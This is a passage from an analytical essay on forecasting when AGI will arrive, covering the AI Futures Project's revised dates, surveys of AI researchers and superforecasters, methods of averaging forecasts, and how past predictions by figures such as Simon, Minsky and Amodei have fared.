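Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now Lifland and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

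They reached this date in several ways, including by extrapolating "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Even if progress only continues at its recent rate, this method gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027. Most of these methods use figures from one company, so their agreement is little evidence that the figures are right.

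The authors also went back to the August model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Their median date was February 2027. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in these futures than in most of the first set.

This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is broadly right. But when an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, that is a reason to doubt the model. If a rival model had given it 40%, the evidence would favour the rival by more than ten to one. The authors looked for what they had got wrong but could not reach strong conclusions, so they may be relying on futures that match November's figure for the wrong reasons.

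They still had good reason to move their dates. A forecaster who sees something he thought very unlikely and doesn't change his forecast is ignoring the evidence. How far they should move depends on whether METR is right about the acceleration. A 1.3-fold acceleration, which METR also considered plausible, would have been much less surprising.

### Google DeepMind's report

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, had found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

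Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by the end of November the company had begun attributing Gemini's gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next models.

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company needs increasing research effort just to keep progress steady. AI could be providing much of that effort at Google DeepMind without speeding up progress. The conflict with METR's estimate may also be smaller than it seems, because the two companies use different indexes and AI may be helping Anthropic more than Google DeepMind.

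The date of the first AGI depends more on the fastest company than on the average one. A real doubling at Anthropic would bring the date forward even if nothing had changed at Google DeepMind. But Google DeepMind's report makes it riskier to assume the acceleration holds across AI research, and it is a reason to wonder whether Anthropic's measurements explain part of it.

### Trends and laws

Popper's complaint that historicists mistake trends for laws applies to all these forecasts, whichever company is right. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes what has happened in some place over some period. Population growth, his example, may continue for hundreds or thousands of years and then change within a decade. He still thought trends were useful, because people can explain a trend by finding the conditions that sustain it, and then predict that it will continue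 for as long as those conditions last.

Cotra's calculation is easy to examine in this way because it separates the trends. In the example above, spending on the largest training run rises from $5 million to $330 billion in 30 years. Another 30 years at that rate would bring it to about $22 quadrillion, roughly 200 times what the world now produces in a year. So that trend cannot last much beyond 2050, and later progress would have to come from cheaper computing and better algorithms. Time horizons combine all these causes in one number, so a forecaster who looks only at the graph cannot tell which is about to run out.

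The conditions behind the trend in time horizons probably include rising spending, a supply of tasks that software can check, and a steady flow of new ideas. A Popperian will object most to counting on new ideas. Some people consider reasoning models a new idea, and the trend got faster after they appeared. A forecaster who extends the line to 2030 assumes that ideas of similar value will keep arriving, without explaining why they should.

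Forecasters can reply with a good precedent. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, and engineers kept to that pace only by inventing things that nobody could have described at the start. Industries with thousands of researchers can apparently produce new knowledge at a fairly even rate. But one of the people who discussed Yudkowsky's essay noted that chips were approaching physical limits, which would end the trend however inventive the engineers were.

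Trends can speed up as well as slow down, as happened in 2026, though Popper's warning is often taken as a reason to expect AGI later than the trends suggest. If METR is right, AI began to contribute heavily to its own development, a condition that had not held before, and forecasts based on the earlier rate gave dates that were too late. The new rate can't be treated as a law either, since it has lasted only about a year.

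### Whether the revisions show learning

The AI Futures Project revised its dates four times in a year, which critics can present as evidence that its forecasts have no basis. The revisions do look bad if each date was supposed to be right, but they are easier to defend as changes in a probability, since a forecaster who receives new evidence and never changes their estimate must be ignoring it.

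A forecaster who is learning from evidence rather than drifting should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If Lifland had known in April that his date would be earlier in August, he should have given the earlier date in April. All three revisions in 2026 moved to earlier dates, but if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The December 2025 revision moved to later dates, which would be odd for people determined to show that AGI is close.

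The size of the changes can also be tested. Suppose a forecaster first gives an event a 50% chance and eventually learns whether it happens. If he handles the evidence correctly, the squares of his changes in probability will add up to 0.25 on average. Going from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and then to 80% gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.27 before the outcome is even known. A forecaster who often makes changes like that is probably overreacting to news. The group's headline dates cannot be tested this way, because the milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to a Superhuman AI Researcher. It would help readers if every update gave the probability of reaching the same milestone by the same date.

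The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their number. Most of the April change came from new measurements of how fast horizons were growing, and the November change came mainly from an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace. Both times, the authors had said what they expected, saw something different and revised their forecast in the direction of the new evidence. They were learning from their errors, although November's surprise also shows that in August they had been too sure how fast AI would speed up its own development.

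Forecasters have learned much less about the target than about the rate of progress. No company has had an Automated Coder, so nobody can measure whether it needs a horizon of three years, one year or one month, or an uplift of 20 rather than the 32 in the median case of the group's full model. Kokotajlo may have been right to cut the horizon from three years to one, but nobody could confirm that from Opus 4.6's performance. Critics who call the dates ungrounded therefore have a strong case about the target, but a much weaker one about the rate of progress.

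The November forecast will be easier to judge than most. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would be hard to dispute, and METR or others can measure Anthropic's pace again before then. If that pace is closer to 1.3 times the old rate than to twice it, the authors will have to move their dates later, as they did in December 2025.

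## Dates drawn from expert opinion

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who choose their own inputs, while surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people who need not have built a model. A survey's median date mainly describes the people who answered. It is evidence about AGI only if their opinions respond to whatever determines when AGI will come. Two thousand astronomers asked for the date of the next solar eclipse would all name the same day, because each could calculate it. AI researchers, by contrast, give dates for human-level AI that range from a few years away to hundreds. A larger sample measures the average of these opinions more precisely but does not make any of them better informed.

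### Four surveys of AI researchers

One of the earlier polls is by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a one in two chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors of AI papers four times with nearly identical questions. The first three rounds gave these dates for HLMI:

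| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave a date of 2059 for the second round. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved that date to 2060.

For the third round, reported in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals and found 18,459 working email addresses. After paying half of a pilot group as a trial, it offered everyone $50, and about 15% replied.

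With that response rate, the sample could be skewed. AI Impacts tried to reduce this risk by telling people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". It also compared those who answered with those who did not. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

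Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, so researchers had good reason to revise their estimates. But the dates for 32 specific tasks in the surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change, but the contrast is still large. It suggests that many researchers changed their general impression of how far off human-level AI was much more than their view of the steps towards it.

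AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Not every date moved earlier, however. The date for solving a Millennium Prize problem moved later by about four years.

### How thousands of answers become one year

Each person who answered the HLMI question in 2023 gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability for every year, then averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, which may differ from the median researcher's own 50% date.

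The wording of the question greatly affected the result. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the answers differ just as much before any curve-fitting. When people were given probabilities and asked for years, the median answers were 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. When they were given years and asked for probabilities, the medians were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from what the two groups knew.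 Perhaps people prefer to give modest numbers, whether they are asked for years or percentages.

Nobody knows which wording of the question produces more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, so 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. But the wording cannot explain the change since 2022, because even the later date is earlier than that year's combined forecast.

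The method of combining experts' answers also affects the forecast. Suppose three experts put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 60%, 5% and 1%. The mean is 22%, while the median is 5%. For 2100, the same experts say 100%, 95% and 25%, for a mean of 73% and a median of 95%. Compared with the median, the mean makes HLMI look more likely in the near future, because one optimist can raise it, and less likely in the long run, because one sceptic can lower it. Adamczewski finds this pattern in all the survey questions he examines.

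Averaging the years directly would be much worse. The median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median and to combine the HLMI answers with those about full automation of labour, which were much later. The table compares the result with the published forecast for HLMI:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
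|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, HLMI only (Grace and colleagues) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Median, both questions (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore give either 2047 or 2073 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. He is much more confident that reports of the survey should show how far the experts disagreed, and he advises against quoting the 50% year alone. For automation by 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

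### The LEAP panel's 2050

In a LEAP survey held between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that they will. The median superforecaster also said 80%, but gave a date of 2047.

These dates are easy to misread. The heading of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary gives 2050 but leaves out the condition. Accounting for that condition moves the date at which the odds are even to about 2058.

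The condition can also make a sceptic look like an optimist. A panellist might think that language models have a 40% chance of leading to AGI by the 2040s, and that if they fail, nobody will build it this century. That panellist could answer the second question with 2035, one of the earliest dates on the panel, while believing that AGI will probably not arrive before 2100.

Readers could also misunderstand what is being predicted. The summary's main text compares AGI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. A reader who relied on the footnote would take 2050 as the date for a harder milestone.

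The institute itself misread the answers to its earlier question about scenarios for 2030. It first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. According to a correction in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

The panel answered before OpenAI released Astra and before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in response to that estimate, and LEAP's experts may have too, though probably by less. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked forecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, although the coding agents of late 2025 had appeared between the two surveys. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered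 both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters can change their answers whenever they like, so their pooled date updates faster. In 2020 they put AGI about fifty years away. By early 2025 their median was 2031. It was 2033 by February 2026 and April 2030 in early December 2026.

80,000 Hours criticises the site's definition of AGI as both too strict and too lenient. It requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, so a system that does most office work could still fail. But it does not require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also choose to take part and seem unusually interested in AI.

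Forecasts from two groups of skilled forecasters show how much such selection might matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using the Metaculus definition. A year later Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The release of ChatGPT probably explains some of the gap, since Samotsvety's previous forecasts had given later dates. But people who expect AI to be important are more likely to study it, and studying it may also persuade people that it is important. It is not possible to separate these two effects using the forecasts.

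### Whether building AI helps people date it

AI researchers know more than most people about what current systems can do and why they fail. But Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about other things that affect progress, such as investment. 80,000 Hours adds that a researcher can publish papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm without thinking much about the field as a whole.

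Some of the answers support this warning. The median respondent gave machines a 30% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2043, but only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by then. These estimates conflict, because every task includes AI research. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could take over, respondents chose computing and mathematical jobs most often. They may have had good reasons, but people also tend to see more difficulty in work they know well.

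The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research gives a broader reason for doubt. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, which is a reason to be wary of dating AGI from a single graph or dismissing all dates because of a single theory of knowledge.

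Tetlock later ran the tournaments that identified the superforecasters. These forecasters mostly answered questions whose answers would be known within about a year, so they could learn from frequent feedback. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast of AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Knowledge of AI seems to help with near-term forecasts. Todd found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that scores on AI tests had risen faster than most panellists expected.

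But being right about next year does not show whose date for AGI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. The groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what will follow from them.

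### What the disagreement shows

Experts disagree too widely for the evidence to have settled when AGI will arrive. In one survey, a quarter of them put the chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. If machines can do every job by then, the first group will have been badly wrong, but the survey gives no way to tell this in advance.

Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them whether they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10% said "a lot".

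Experts can share important knowledge and still disagree about the date, so a critic who concludes from their disagreement that they know nothing about it goes too far. Two doctors may give a patient very different chances of recovery while both know far more than the patient does. Still, the experts' answers vary enough that a reader should not treat the middle of the range as an established fact.

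80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts can still be a reason to act. If 30% of experts said a plane was going to explode and 70% said it was not, passengers would be unwise to board. The comparison supports taking early dates seriously, but it gives less support to any particular probability, because engineers can inspect a plane, while some of what determines the date of AGI may not exist yet.

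### Whether averaging can add knowledge

The case for averaging starts from a fact about the Brier score. For any set of forecasts of one event,

average of the individual scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three experts give AGI by 2035 a chance of 10%, 40% and 70%, for an average of 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' squared errors average 0.42, while the average forecast has a squared error of 0.36. If it does not, these are 0.22 and 0.16. The difference is 0.06 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. A reader who cannot tell which expert is best should therefore expect a smaller squared error from the average forecast than from an expert picked at random.

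This result would hold even if the experts knew nothing and picked their numbers at random. Averaging protects the reader from relying on the worst forecaster, but it does not guarantee that the average is accurate.

Averaging is most powerful when people make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out. If *n* people's dates are each wrong by typically *s* years, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is typically wrong by

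*s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question are each typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors were independent, their average would be wrong by only about six months, which is implausible. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be wrong by 14 years, and the whole group would be about as useful as two independent experts.

AI researchers probably share many errors, since they read the same papers and react to the same products. The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 is hard to explain if each was relying on separate information. Metaculus forecasters can also see the pooled estimate before they give their own. If everyone in a survey has overlooked the same obstacle, or the same shortcut, surveying more people like them will not reveal it.

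Popper's followers can therefore say that an average contains only ideas that at least one contributor has already had. Supporters of surveys can accept this and reply that much of the relevant knowledge already exists but is scattered. One researcher may know how quickly robots are improving, and another may know which training methods have stopped working. Combining what they know could produce a better forecast than either could make alone.

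A simple average is a poor way to combine separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and each then learns a different fact that raises the figure to 40%. Their average is 40%, but if the facts are independent, someone who knew both should say 64%, because each fact multiplied the odds by about 2.7. For this reason, Tetlock's team often moved the averages in its tournaments further from 50%. Applying that correction to AI researchers' forecasts would be risky, because if they were all reacting to the same fact, 40% would be right.

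Forecasters' written reasons show whether they are using different evidence or repeating the same point. LEAP collects these reasons, but the AI Impacts surveys mostly collect numbers, so their readers can't tell whether similar answers were reached independently.

AI Impacts defends its surveys as a source of rough estimates, though it says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. But governments deciding how fast to act on AI already rely on some view of the future. AI Impacts argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the official making the decision.

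Surveys could make better use of what researchers know by asking how likely it is that known methods are enough, then asking for one date if they are and another if they aren't. Researchers who work with those methods every day have experience that helps them judge the methods, but much less that helps them guess when someone will find a missing idea, so readers could weight the answers differently.

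## How past dates have fared

The founders of AI research expected too much of its methods, despite knowing them better than anyone. In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers, in a lecture he wrote with Allen Newell, that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be "the world's chess champion", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and would write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

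The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. AI had certainly fulfilled the prediction about theorems by September 2026, and perhaps earlier by a generous standard. In an email exchange about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a fair verdict on what he and Newell thought machines would one day do, but their dates were decades too early.

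None of the four predictions was about AGI. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces the best-known early forecasts that were, or seemed to be, about AGI and reads them in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as driving earth-moving machinery. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon was still forecasting what machines would be able to do by 1980, and he was wrong.

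In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the Minsky forecast critics like best, but it is probably not his. He vehemently denied having said it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

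The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges for his predictions and revised them. In 1962 he guessed that 1978 would be the year machines began to design better machines, with explosive results. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was sixteen years later than his earlier date, and no such machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his range.

These men were more optimistic than most of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The last group was the largest, and it was right, since no human-level AI had appeared by 2022. Judging the period by its famous optimists makes its forecasts look worse than they were.

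The optimists mistakenly expected more work to solve problems that needed new ideas. Some believed that whatever made a program good at chess would prove to be the core of all intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed this in 1965, and Muehlhauser, who expected to find the critique weak, judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different kind of computer, one that would be very hard to invent. By 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of AI, was saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take between five and 500 years.

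Popper's followers can claim this episode as support, since the founders chose their dates without accounting for ideas that nobody had yet. But Dreyfus and Shannon based their doubts on what the programs of the day did, not on a theory about how knowledge grows. They argued that further work of the same kind would not be enough. Apparently people could judge whether known methods were enough, even when nobody could say how long new ones would take.

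### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 95 dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

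One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody can refute it during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study became famous for another, mistaken finding, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and they agree this was an error. Ray Kurzweil and several others counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others.

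Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by background. Those working specifically on AGI expected it soonest, though the groups were small. Of the AGI researchers, 54% had given a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the whole set, and inferred that the newer ones probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison uses a biased sample. If three people in 1990 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 40 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012 but the third would not. A collection of failed predictions therefore contains mostly short forecasts, whatever people in general believed.

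The dates are a skewed sample. AI Impacts' cleaned version of the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 predictions, shows that people who volunteer a date in public give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people give in surveys. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

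Even if forecasters always say AGI is twenty years away, they may not be ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median forecast twenty years ahead, just as an atom that has not yet decayed keeps the same half-life. But keeping that figure at 3.4% through both the disappointments of the 1970s and the release of ChatGPT would be hard to defend.

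Other forecasters have kept the same date as it drew nearer. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, has centred his forecast of AGI on 2028 since around 2010. Neither date has passed, and both seemed eccentric for most of that time. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will deserve credit for naming the year early and sticking to it, but less than headlines are likely to give him, because with so many dates on record somebody was bound to be close.

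### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, and it also asked about AGI. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. They finished on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AGI would count as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it had. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median probabilities:

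| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The last row is the opinion of five people. The answers also depended on how the organisers asked. After the tournament, in a survey that paid nothing for accuracy, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, so the definition may explain part of the gap.

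Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled, including four on AI's performance on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on those four an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

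The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they had not underrated all technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had expected. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

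### Todd's scores

The most detailed recent scoring is by Todd, who in October 2026 compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. His main results, including those for his own forecasts on the LEAP panel, were these:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
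| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

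According to Todd, the public and superforecasters underestimated AI the most. Only company leaders tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

He gives two reasons for his misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether this would last, he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. This was a reasonable hedge, but it turned out wrong. Second, he mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test as a small step, when it is a doubling and may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

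Todd has a stake in finding that nearly everyone was too cautious, because it helps to vindicate him. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He also chose which comparisons to present and graded some of his own informal predictions. But he did not write the LEAP questions, he answered them before the outcomes were known, and the two predictions he calls clear misses are his own.

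Some forecasters did anticipate the pace of progress, though. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter on AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults (88% against 80.9%), and too low on a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%). They forecast revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and they expected the public to worry about AI about three times as much as it did. These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

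Older studies also disagree about the direction of the error. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the dates that AI researchers had given in 2016 for 32 milestones to be, on the whole, "just right". Piper found that researchers and superforecasters were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy found that the direction depended on what was being forecast. People had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

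### Company leaders, and a warning to radiologists

Todd judges that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. One of the clearest cases, a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits this pattern. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fortune (2025) took "the code" to mean all the code that anyone produces. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered only code at Anthropic, which made the forecast easier to meet, and still judged it wrong. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that the company's staff added to its software, though 90% on some teams.

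Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months, two or three times as long as Amodei had said. It was more troubled that Amodei then told an interviewer the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but narrowed the claim to "many teams" when asked to confirm it. News reports repeated the first version. When a forecaster grades himself this generously, readers can't tell how much to discount his next date.

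AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks Amodei's forecast as a miss, along with three others:

- Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. On any ordinary meaning of "smarter", this was wrong. In 2026 an AI manager was still ordering eggs for a café that could not cook them.
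- Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. The verdict here is harsher than the wording deserves. Altman said "may", which no outcome can refute, and programmers were handing whole projects to agents by December.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

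The website grades Hinton by the number of American radiologists, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This is a good test of his advice, since a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff, but a weaker test of his forecast, which was about how well machines would read scans. Machines could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them, because radiologists do other work and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more.

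The website's total of one hit in five settled forecasts means very little, because the site records "the loudest public predictions" and people tend to be loud about things that others find hard to believe. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* notes that most famous people in AI never make forecasts precise enough to track, so the few who do get all the blame.

Todd's rule is also much less comforting over longer periods. Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. If it takes one to three times as long as he said, AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2040. Amodei said in August 2023 that something close to AGI might be two or three years away, and in January 2025 he again spoke of two to three years. The three years he gave in 2023 ended in August 2026, a few days before OpenAI released Astra, so whether he was right depends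 on whether Astra counts as close to AGI.

### From test scores to a date for AGI

Underestimating AI's test scores is probably only modest evidence that a forecaster has also put AGI too late. In the tournament, AI experts gave the four surprising results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one. But better language models probably explain most of them, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts' view by perhaps three to one.

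Even that is evidence only about who understood AI tests, not about who has the right date for AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, accuracy did not distinguish people who gave early dates from those who gave late ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on settled questions and beliefs about the risks of the coming century. So far, good short-term forecasters have not shared a long-term view that others could adopt.

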